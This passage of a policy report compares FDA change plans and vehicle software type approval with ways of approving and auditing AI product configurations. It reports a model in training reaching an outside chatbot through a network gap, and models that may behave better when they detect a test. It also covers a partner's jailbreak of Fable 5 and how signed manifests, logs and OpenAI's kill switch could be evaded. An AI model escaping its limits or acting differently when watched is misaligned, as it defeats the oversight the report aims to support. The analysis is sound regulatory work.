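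The description of modifications lists what will change. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as better accuracy after retraining, support for another camera, or improved performance for one group of patients. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker must also state how often updates may happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. A plan can therefore cover a device that adapts by itself or differs from one hospital to the next. The changes cannot take the device outside its intended use, and they should generally keep it to the same medical conditions and patients.

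The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It covers data collection, retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and the release of the update, including what the maker will tell users and when it would withdraw the update. The maker has to keep test data separate from training data. In the 2024 text, FDA asks the maker to compare the changed device with both the original and the latest version, and to commit not to release a change that fails its tests. But Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a release. If the maker traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it may test again. That is reasonable if a loose cable caused the failure, but it also lets a maker with a weak result look for an excuse to repeat the test.

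In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and explains how they affect one another. Each added change increases the number of possible combinations, as each optional tool does, but FDA prefers short lists of changes, which keeps the assessment manageable.

Authorization makes the plan binding. If a maker departs from it, the device can become legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can then seek to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, which protects against gradual drift across the market. The updated version can become a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

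### One change inside a plan and one outside it

FDA gives the example of software that monitors patients' vital signs in intensive care and sounds an alarm at the onset of instability. The software's authorized plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original detects 92% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points.

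The maker collects new data as the protocol requires, retrains the model and tests it on 2,000 emergencies. False alarms fall significantly, and the new model detects 91.5% of the emergencies. Treating the original 92% as exact, the maker can be 95% confident that the true sensitivity is at least

0.915 − 1.645 × √(0.915 × 0.085 / 2,000) ≈ 0.905.

That is above the 90% limit, so the model passes. The maker updates the label, informs users and records the change, without a new submission. If the test had included only 200 emergencies, the same 91.5% result would have given a lower bound of about 88.3%, and the maker could not have released the model. An authorized plan therefore needs to specify the statistical method and sample size as well as the pass mark.

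In the second scenario, the maker retrains the model, notices that it can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. FDA would require a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions and the maker made no such claim for the original device. Nurses might well treat a patient differently after a forecast than after an alarm, so accurately detecting instability at its onset wouldn't show that the forecasts were safe to act on.

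A listed change can also fall outside a plan because of how the maker carries it out. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That change also needs a new submission.

Most makers still don't use a plan. According to a count in the journal *Biomedicines*, about a sixth of the 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized in 2024 had one. There is even less experience with large language models. When FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but no generative one for that purpose. This doesn't cover later authorizations or generative devices for other uses. FDA has said that it will look for ways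 to mark devices built on large language models in its public list. Other regulators could then see what terms it sets for them.

### What recalls reveal

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI-enabled devices that FDA had authorized by November 2024 and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. A recall often means a correction, such as a software patch, and doesn't necessarily take the device off the market.

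The early timing suggests that problems were getting past the first review, which is plausible because a 510(k) usually requires no clinical trial. The overall rate is harder to interpret because many of the devices had been on sale for only a few years, and a maker that monitors its product carefully will find more faults to recall. The study also didn't separate faults present at authorization from those introduced by later changes, so it can't show whether the change test catches the right changes. To find this out, an AI regulator would have to record the exact configuration involved in every incident from the start.

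### Patients who built their own systems

In medicine, too, people assemble unapproved systems from approved parts, much as developers build scaffolds around a model. Some people with type 1 diabetes use Loop, a free iPhone app that they compile from published code. It reads a glucose sensor, predicts glucose levels and adjusts an insulin pump about every five minutes. For years, many users relied on old pumps that the app could control through a security weakness.

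In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against using diabetes devices that it had not authorized for sale. A patient using an unauthorized dosing system had received an insulin overdose and needed medical treatment. The glucose sensor was authorized, but an unauthorized program had converted its signal into readings that were repeatedly too high. The dosing system gave more insulin in response to those readings, so approving the sensor alone could not have prevented the overdose.

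The home-built systems could also work well. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop. Their average time in the target glucose range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no control group, and people willing to compile their own medical software are not typical patients. It still gave Tidepool, a nonprofit turning Loop into a commercial-grade product, evidence to submit to FDA. In January 2023 FDA cleared Tidepool Loop for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. The clearance covers Tidepool's version but not the copies that patients compile and alter at home.

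This is an encouraging precedent for approving a user-built scaffold after the fact, once someone takes responsibility for a fixed version and collects evidence on it. It is less useful for dealing with copies that stay outside the scheme. A warning may be a proportionate response when a patient builds Loop, because they mainly risk their own health, but someone who builds a hacking agent puts other people at risk.

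### Approving parts instead of combinations

By then, FDA had also begun reviewing the parts of some automated insulin systems separately. It used De Novo classification to create three categories of parts that can work together: glucose sensors in 2018, and pumps and dosing controllers in 2019. Each category has its own requirements. If each had five products, FDA could review 15 parts instead of 125 complete systems.

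The requirements are strict enough that other makers can rely on them. For readings below 70 mg/dL, which indicate low blood sugar, a sensor's maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of the reference value. In the same study, the sensor must never show a reading below 70 when the true value is above 180, or a reading above 180 when the true value is below 70. The maker of a controller can then design for errors of a known size. Makers must also secure the connection between parts, keep logs and plan for lost signals. They still have to validate the connections they offer.

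An AI regulator could approve tools in a similar way, by requiring that a document-search tool, for instance, reads only certain files, returns at most a set amount of text and logs every request. This would suit requirements that software can enforce. But whereas a glucose reading is a number that a laboratory can check and always passes from the sensor to the controller, a search tool returns free text that an agent may send to any other tool it has. A regulator would therefore still need limits on the whole agent, like the ceiling that Hsu and colleagues propose.

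### Four changes to an AI agent

To try FDA's test on the coding agent at Larch Bank, the invented holder of the specimen certificate, we replace serious injury with serious harm, meaning leaked secrets or dangerous code reaching customers.

Suppose first that an engineer rewords the system prompt. Larch's certificate lapses after any edit to the prompt, whereas FDA lets makers record cosmetic changes without a new approval. Correcting a spelling mistake seems cosmetic. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's text short probably looked like a matter of style too, but it hurt coding quality. FDA notes that unintended effects are less likely when software consists of modules with clear boundaries. A prompt has no such boundaries, because a model processes every instruction in the context of the others. Larch would therefore have to run its tests before it could call even a small edit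 cosmetic. This partly reverses FDA's order, in which the maker first reasons about what a change could do and then tests to confirm its answer.

A new tool is easier to classify. If Larch adds a code formatter that runs in the existing sandbox and has no new access, the change creates no obvious risk of serious harm, and Larch could record it after checking performance. To add a general web browser, however, Larch would have to loosen the rule that the agent may contact only one outside host, which helps prevent leaks. As with the surgical robot, moving that limit would require a new approval.

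Doubling the token budget from 400,000 to 800,000 gives the agent no new permissions, but it could significantly affect performance. AISI found that success on hacking tasks rises steadily with each doubling. If Larch raises the budget because it expects much better results, FDA's rule on deliberate improvements would already call for an application. A PCCP would suit this change well, because Larch could ask in advance for a maximum of 800,000 tokens, name the tests the agent must pass at that level, and raise the budget once the agent passes them.

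Under FDA's approach, replacing a misuse classifier would normally need a new approval, even if the replacement is better, because the classifier is a safeguard. FDA takes this view when the maker of an infusion pump replaces one blockage alarm with two that tell the nurse where the blockage is. Adding a second classifier as a backup would be easier, provided the first already controlled the risk adequately. Caution is reasonable because a new classifier may miss requests that the old one caught. But if attackers have found a way past the old one, waiting for approval leaves the system exposed. Larch's certificate deals with this by covering a later version that passes the attached tests, which amounts to a small PCCP.

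### Where the comparison fails

These answers were possible because Larch's certificate specifies an approved use. A medical device likewise has an intended use, which its maker relies on to decide which harms to consider, which patients to include in tests and which aspects of performance matter. A general-purpose assistant has no equivalent. Users may ask it for anything from legal advice to computer code, so there is no single kind of performance for a reviewer to protect. The reviewer also cannot spot a major change of use when the product already accepts almost any request.

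A regulator could require developers to name an intended use for each approved configuration. This would suit a bank's coding agent, but it would exclude the most widely used AI products or split them into hundreds of approvals. The regulator could instead list harms that no configuration may cause and check whether a change makes any of them more likely. This wouldn't require an intended use, but the regulator would learn little about whether the system does its ordinary work properly.

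Speed is another obstacle. FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker. At the rate that Bonsai counted, about 67 new versions of Claude Code would appear in that time. Most changes would therefore have to fall inside a plan or below the threshold, and the developer would decide which ones did. FDA can check such decisions by inspecting the maker's records, and can refuse a PMA if the maker's quality controls don't meet the rules. An AI regulator without similar powers would rely on the developer's word.

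The deployer, meaning the business that builds or runs a system on someone else's model, may not control the change. In one of FDA's examples, a supplier releases a new version of an oxygen sensor used in a patient monitor. The monitor's maker only has to record the software update needed to connect it, because the sensor's specifications for collecting and processing data haven't changed. A company that builds on someone else's language model rarely has a specification that detailed. If the provider replaces the model, the company can't tell from the interface alone whether its prompts and safeguards will still work, so it would need advance notice and access to the old version while it repeats its tests.

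## Identifying and checking the approved version in use: how vehicle type approval does it

Inspectors and companies that build on someone else's model both need a way to tell which version is running. Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They approve a design once, the maker builds hundreds of thousands of cars to that design, and any of those cars may later receive new software or be altered by its owner.

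### From one tested car to a production line

Under type approval, an authority approves a vehicle design, and the maker may then sell every vehicle it builds to that design. In the EU, the maker applies to the authority of one member country, and the other members must accept its approval. Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations on single systems, such as No. 79 on steering, and countries that apply a UN regulation recognize each other's approvals under it. An EU whole-vehicle approval combines these system approvals. In the United States, makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies emissions before sale.

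EU law classifies vehicle designs by *type*, then *variant*, then *version*. Passenger cars of the same type share a maker and the essential parts of the body structure. Cars of the same variant also share features such as the body style, the kind of engine and the number of driven axles. Cars of the same version also have the same engine capacity, maximum power and number of seats, among other things. A hatchback that comes with a gasoline engine or an electric motor, each at two power levels, would be one type with two variants and four versions.

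A test laboratory, which the rules call a technical service, tests vehicles that represent the type rather than every version. It usually picks those it expects to do worst, such as the heaviest version for a braking test. This is the dominance argument again, and it works better for vehicles than for AI agents. Other things being equal, a heavier car is harder to stop, whereas an agent with more tools may do better or worse.

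Before granting approval, the authority also examines how the maker controls its production. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car, declaring that the car matches an approved type, variant and version. Any EU country will accept that certificate and register the car without testing it. To keep the certificates accurate, the maker has to test samples from the production line, and the authority checks the results and can visit the factory. The legal term for this is conformity of production. If the cars no longer match the approved type, the authority can withdraw the approval.

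The maker must notify the authority when it changes the design. The authority records a "revision" if the file has changed but the vehicle needs no further tests. It grants an "extension" if the change requires new tests or alters what the approval certificate states. If the change is too large for either, such as a different body structure, the authority requires a new approval.

### Auditing the update process

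Software made this harder, because a maker can now change a car's steering or braking long after the buyer has registered it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers such updates. The approval authority first assesses the maker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, evaluating, recording and delivering updates. The authority then assesses whether a particular vehicle type can receive updates safely.

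*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that this is very different from a conventional regulation. The maker submits its management system for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. The Dutch authority, RDW, describes the same order in *Software updates*. An audit comes first, then a certificate for the update system, and only then an application for the vehicle.

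The certificate lasts at most three years. Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, as reposted by Glama, the authority may check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. If the certificate merely expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid, but the maker can't get new approvals without a current certificate. The authority or its technical service also tests a vehicle of the type to check whether the maker has built in the protections it described.

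The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) made all this part of whole-vehicle approval and included the update system in the arrangements for conformity of production. Since July 7, 2026, EU countries have had to refuse registration to new complete vehicles that don't comply. The deadline is July 2029 for vehicles that a second manufacturer finishes, such as a van built on another company's chassis.

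### A number for the approved software

Regulation 156 introduced the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) to link the software in a car to its approvals. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to the steering approval. That software may be spread over several of the car's computers. The maker assigns the number and keeps a register of every software version it covers, with checksums or similar data to detect alterations. An inspector can read the number through the diagnostic port that mechanics use.

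The number changes only when a software change leads to an extension or a new approval. If the maker fixes a harmless bug in the steering software, the file and its checksum change but the R79SWIN stays the same, so two cars with the same number may run different code. In AI certificate terms, the number identifies a class of equivalents, while the register records the exact versions. This avoids a new approval for every bug fix, but the number's reliability depends on the maker's judgment about which changes matter.

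### Following one update over the air

Suppose Heron, an invented carmaker, wants to update the lane-keeping assistance in 80,000 cars already on the road so that it steers harder in bends. Heron would take roughly these steps under Regulation 156.

1. Heron identifies the cars and checks the last known hardware and software of each, since some may have a different steering unit.
2. It looks for effects on connected systems, such as stability control.
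3. It decides whether the update affects an approval. It has to consider whether entries in the approval file must change, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any altered function affects the approval. The laboratory tested the steering with less force, so those results no longer apply.
4. Heron notifies the authority that approved the steering. The authority may accept that the modified car still complies, or require a new test report. Here it asks for the report, the car passes, and the authority grants an extension.
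5. Heron assigns a new R79SWIN and updates its register. As UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets out, it also records the purpose of the update, the systems affected, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its checks.
6. Before installation, the driver can see what the update changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. The car checks that it has enough power to finish, and to recover if something goes wrong. If installation on the move might be unsafe, Heron has to ensure that nobody can drive the car until it is complete.
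7. The driver learns whether the update worked. If it failed, the car returns to the previous version or enters a safe state.

Most of the risk to the scheme lies in the third step. If Heron wrongly decides that the update doesn't affect an approval, it can release the update without asking anyone, and the R79SWIN won't change. An auditor might discover the error later from the records, as an FDA inspector might with a medical device, but by then the update would be in 80,000 cars.

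### The 2026 amendments

The original regulation let makers choose whether to use these numbers. If a car didn't store them, the maker could declare its software versions to the authority instead. The 01 series of amendments makes the numbers a condition for updating cars after registration. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it in November 2025 with 42 votes in favor and none against, according to *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Such amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025).

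The Art of Service's *UNECE WP.29 R156*, a compliance vendor's summary, dates the new version to June 4, 2026, and reports that authorities will accept approvals under the original until September 1, 2030. If a car is approved under the new version, the maker may update its software after registration only if every approval the maker assesses for the update has its own number. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paper before the UN working group on software updates interprets the rule as exempting systems that the maker doesn't plan to update.

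The separate regulations for brakes, steering and other systems still need provisions for the numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a draft that would add them. The draft would also let a maker hold separate approvals for the software in new cars and the software in cars already registered, which may have older hardware or predate a rule change. It would keep an approval open after production ends if the maker still intends to update the cars. A UN committee discussed the draft in September 2026 and asked for an amended version at its next session.

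These problems have been known since at least 2021, when slides for the carmaker Stellantis listed software numbers in other regulations and the law on updates after registration as unresolved (Zastrow, 2021). The remedy is also disputed. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in February 2026 OICA, the international association of carmakers, doubted that provisions in each regulation would add much and warned of circular references. The Netherlands has concerns about multiple approvals and about what happens when production stops.

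Authorities are also still asking how the numbers should work in practice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* summarizes three questions from Japan. The first is whether a maker may assign a number when it moves an existing approval to the new version of Regulation 156. The second is whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the maker's register. The third is whether a maker can carry out an update that affects an approval under a regulation that doesn't yet refer to the numbers. The second question matters most for enforcement, because an inspector in one country who reads a valid-looking number from a car needs the register to find out which software the car should be running.

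Another dispute is over whether the authority that audits a maker's process should also approve its vehicles. Germany reported a case in which one authority certified the maker's management system and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Several countries want a single authority to do both, but industry groups object that makers would then need several approvals of the same system. The working group's September minutes record no consensus, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. An AI regulator could avoid this dispute by deciding at the start who audits a developer, who approves its products and who may read the records.

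### After the car is sold

After a car is sold, the main routine check is periodic inspection. EU countries must inspect a passenger car within four years of first registration and at least every two years after that. Regulation 156 requires makers to be able to supply information about software numbers for these inspections, so an inspector could compare the number in the car with the approved one.

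An ordinary inspection is much less thorough than an approval test. It mainly checks for wear and obvious defects. For years, the usual smoke test missed many diesel cars whose owners had removed the particulate filter. Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany have since introduced a test that counts particles in the exhaust, which detects a missing filter whatever the car's software reports.

Owners can legally alter their cars, but some changes require a new approval. In Germany, a car's operating permit lapses if a change turns the car into a different kind of vehicle, is likely to endanger other road users, or worsens its exhaust emissions or noise. The owner can have an expert examine the altered car and then apply for a new permit for that one vehicle. Many parts come with their own approval or expert report, so the owner doesn't have to repeat the whole approval process. The FDA similarly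 reviews glucose sensors and insulin pumps separately.

The UN working group is considering something similar for electronic add-ons that could affect a car's cybersecurity. A UK paper from July 2026 sorts modifications by how deeply they interact with the vehicle, starting with parts of negligible risk. Devices that control vehicle functions would need their own approval. A later, more cautious UK draft would at first cover only components that draw power or read data through existing approved interfaces. An AI regulator could make the same distinction between a tool that only reads approved files and one that can act.

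Many owners never apply. Some pay a tuner to "remap" the engine, replacing the settings in its control software to get more power. Owners of diesel trucks may also remove the particulate filter or disable the equipment that reduces nitrogen oxides. They usually need altered software for this too, because the original software would detect the missing or disabled equipment and might limit the engine's power.

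The EPA's November 2020 report *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* estimated that more than 550,000 diesel pickups had lost their emission controls over the previous decade, or about 15% of those originally certified with them. It projected that these trucks would release more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, an effect on air quality comparable to adding more than nine million untampered diesel pickups to the roads. The total is uncertain because the agency extrapolated from evidence in its own civil investigations. The estimate still shows how far owners can depart from an approval even when each truck has a license plate and a known keeper.

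US law forbids tampering with a vehicle's emission controls and selling parts whose main effect is to defeat them. The EPA has mostly pursued the companies that make, sell or install the parts and software, rather than vehicle owners. This makes sense because a single seller can supply thousands of trucks and keeps sales records that investigators can use, while pursuing owners would require a separate case for each one.

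Enforcement against intermediaries also has limits. In 2023 the US government sued eBay over the sale of more than 343,000 such devices on its site. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that the law protecting websites from liability for what their users post also covered these listings.

### Volkswagen and the approved car that cheated

The owners in the EPA's report altered their vehicles after approval, but Volkswagen's cars were approved with software that cheated the emissions test. Laboratories tested cars on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds, and the software recognized the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen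 admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they published results for three diesel cars, and the two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit on the road. The company blamed technical problems and offered a software fix, but California's regulator retested the cars and found emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators refused to certify its next models without an explanation.

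Checking the software's identity wouldn't have exposed this. A new car had the software Volkswagen intended, so the number would have been correct and the checksum would have matched the register. Testing more cars from the production line in the same laboratory wouldn't have helped either, because the software in each would have detected the test. The regulators needed to test cars under conditions that the software wouldn't detect as a test.

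The EU has since added emission tests on public roads. Member states must also test vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year.

For AI, the equivalent would be to test an approved product through ordinary accounts, with requests that look like normal work and without telling the developer. This matters even if every developer is honest, because a language model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included speculation that it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test could pass every inspection with exactly the approved weights, prompt and tools.

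### What carries over to AI

The two-part record of a stable number and a detailed register would suit AI products well. Larch Bank's specimen certificate already has a number, CA-0147, revision 3. The bank's agent could attach it to every log entry and pull request, and a register could list the hashes of the weights, prompt template and scaffold behind it. If Larch replaced its classifier with a later version that passed the attached tests, only the register would change. A new tool would require a new revision. Anyone investigating an incident could then find out what was running at the time.

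Auditing the update process may be even more useful, because no regulator could review every release of a fast-changing product. At the rate Bonsai counted for Claude Code, about 820 versions would appear during a three-year certificate. Suppose an auditor draws 50 update records at random and recognizes any wrong decision among them. If the developer had wrongly classed 41 updates (5%) as needing no approval, the auditor would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If it had misclassified only eight, the chance would be about 40%. Such an audit can reveal a careless process but may easily miss a single serious mistake. Three years is also too long between audits when a product can change this much in a month.

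Testing a representative member of a family carries over less well to AI, for the same reasons that limit the dominance argument. A carmaker's options are also limited because the engine has to fit the body and each new part costs money to design and install, whereas an AI developer can add a tool with a few lines of code.

Car inspectors who distrust the number from the diagnostic port can also check the car itself, by measuring the exhaust or looking underneath for the filter. An inspector who asks a remote AI server for its configuration number receives whatever the operator has programmed it to return. The operator could also change the configuration for every user at once, or for 1% of users for an hour, and restore the approved version before the inspector connects. Sending test requests gives some independent evidence, but it can't confirm which software is running as directly as looking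 under a car can confirm that a part is there.

The authorities can find a registered car's keeper, who needs a valid inspection to keep using the car legally. A bank with an approved agent is in a similar position, and an API customer at least has an account with the provider. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights may be unknown to both the authorities and the provider, and has no reason to bring the system in for inspection.

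## Enforcing an approval inside the developer's own product

In a first-party product such as ChatGPT, the developer holds the weights, writes the system prompt and scaffold, and runs the safeguards on its own machines, so it can keep an approved configuration in place without anyone else's cooperation. It can also check what its servers are running, whereas an inspector who queries them remotely has to trust the answer. For a regulator to rely on the developer's control, the developer needs a gate that stops unapproved configurations from going live, signatures its servers can use to identify the approved one, a log of what ran, and an outside auditor who checks the log.

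### The gate and the signature

Large developers already have release gates for models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to putting sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys any system with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a similar gate for training. Managers of a frontier training run should have to produce structured safety documentation before the run continues, ideally a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those nuclear operators write. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it hasn't yet reached.

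These gates mostly apply to models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies the company's risk process to "covered models" that the company has deployed externally, and to some internal ones. Under configuration approval, a developer would have to go through the gate again whenever it changed the prompt or a safeguard, even if the weights stayed the same. Senior managers can't review a product every 32 hours, which was the average gap between Claude Code versions in Bonsai's count. They would have to approve an envelope and use an automated check to test whether each release falls inside it.

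Once a configuration is approved, the release system can write a manifest, a short file listing the hashes of the weights, prompt template, scaffold and classifiers, and settings such as the default effort level. It signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key. Every server uses the matching public key to check the signature, and won't start if the signature is invalid or if any file's hash differs from the one listed. An engineer who edits the prompt afterwards can't produce a valid signature without the private key, so the developer should keep that key away from the product team. A regulator could also require a second signature from an outside assessor.

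The manifest has to cover settings that engineers can change while the server is running. Many online products read such settings from a central service, so that engineers can turn on a feature for a few users without a new build. If the signature covers only the code, a change like Anthropic's cut in Claude Code's default effort could go unchecked. The servers therefore need to recheck the settings whenever they change. A signature also can't show that the approved code works properly. The caching bug of March 26 got past Claude Code's reviewers, so the signed code would have included it.

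### Logs that an auditor can use

For each request, the server that runs the model should record the time, the certificate number, the manifest's hash, any experiment the user was part of, any classifiers that blocked something, and the model that answered. The application shouldn't write this entry, because a faulty one might log the configuration it was supposed to use instead of the one it actually used.

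Such a log takes little storage. At 100 bytes per entry, a billion requests a day would add 100 gigabytes a day. Monitoring what models do takes far more resources. OpenAI estimates that its new continuous monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A developer can also show a configuration log to an auditor without exposing anyone's conversations, because the log doesn't have to contain them.

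The developer could still edit the log later. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for the transcripts of agents in training, and the same storage would suit configuration logs. The developer could also send the auditor a hash of each day's log at midnight. If the developer deleted an entry a month later, the log would no longer match the auditor's hash.

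That doesn't help if the entry was false when the server wrote it. An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with billing and computing records, and by sending requests from ordinary accounts and looking them up in the log. Brief departures from the approved configuration are very hard to catch this way. If a developer gives 1% of users an unapproved configuration for one hour in a 30-day month, a request sent at a random time from a random account has a 1 in 72,000 chance of reaching it. The auditor would need about 216,000 requests for a 95% chance of reaching it even once, and would then have to notice something odd in the response. Surprise visits are more practical. The auditor picks some running servers, computes the hashes on the spot and compares them with the log.

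### Control Room

OpenAI already enforces permissions this way for its own research. Its *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central service that tracks research jobs using the company's models and can cut off any of them. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism's four steps in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and its code obtains a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, OpenAI requires a link to an approved safety case.
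2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and only then produces output.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or an automated monitor sends Control Room a termination request. The engines then refuse all further requests with that identifier, whichever model they are for.

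The last step takes at most 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of permissions that helps the system handle the volume of requests, and is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request until it returns. At the time of the announcement, this already applied to frontier research, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research within days.

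The check is in the inference engine because only a few pieces of software run the models, while research teams write many different programs and change them often. With the check there, a job that ignores an order to stop may continue to run its own code, but it can't keep getting output from the model. OpenAI also searches continuously for unauthorized engines that might skip the check.

There is little outside evidence of how well this works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test or security assessment, and no figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or acted on false alarms. The system also works only if a person or a monitor triggers it. In September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. The monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later and a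 reviewer acknowledged it within another three, but the run continued until two and a half hours after the alert. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped automatically, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the reviewer had used Control Room on acknowledging the alert, the model would have lost its output about 16 minutes after the request instead of roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes. OpenAI's September guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, but the reviewer did acknowledge this one, so that rule probably wouldn't have helped.

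Control Room covers research workloads, not customer use. OpenAI serves ChatGPT and the API through other systems, which it says are more centralized and already have ways to take a model offline. A regulator who wanted a similar mechanism for products would need to change two things.

Raj and CIOL describe a check of whether a job has permission, not whether it still matches its safety case. A researcher could in principle add a tool after approval and keep using the same identifier, so in a product the engine should also compare the manifest's hash.

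Second, refusing every request during a failure is tolerable for experiments, which can wait, but it would cut off all of a product's users at once. The developer could instead give each server a signed permission that remains valid for, say, six hours if the server loses contact with the approval service, so that the product keeps working through a short outage. However, an operator could then keep a revoked configuration running for six more hours by blocking the connection.

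### One model, two products

The events around two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 show what approving by configuration might involve. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, including classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

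On June 12 the US government placed both under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the country, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports the government's account that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave it Mythos-level capabilities. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a wider worry in Washington that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. If the government was right about the jailbreak, the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had largely disappeared, and the public had access to something close to Mythos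 5.

Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, complaining that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It later reviewed Amazon's report with officials. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that if a jailbreak this narrow justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, applying that standard generally would halt new releases by every leading developer.

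Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. But the comparison with weaker models is the right test of whether the jailbreak gave users anything new, and other laboratories could repeat that test if they had the report. The government hasn't made an equally detailed case in public, and Gold describes the risks that it worked on with Anthropic as undisclosed.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, and Anthropic restored access for some US organizations. He didn't mention Fable 5 (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

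Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that highly of the old safeguards, it is unclear how much the new classifier contributed to the government's decision. Anthropic's other promises may have mattered as much. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

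Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but this was an export control decision, not a formal approval of a configuration. Lifting the order meant Anthropic no longer needed a license to export the two models. According to Reuters' report on the letter, that permission covered the models by name and did not depend on a particular version of their classifiers.

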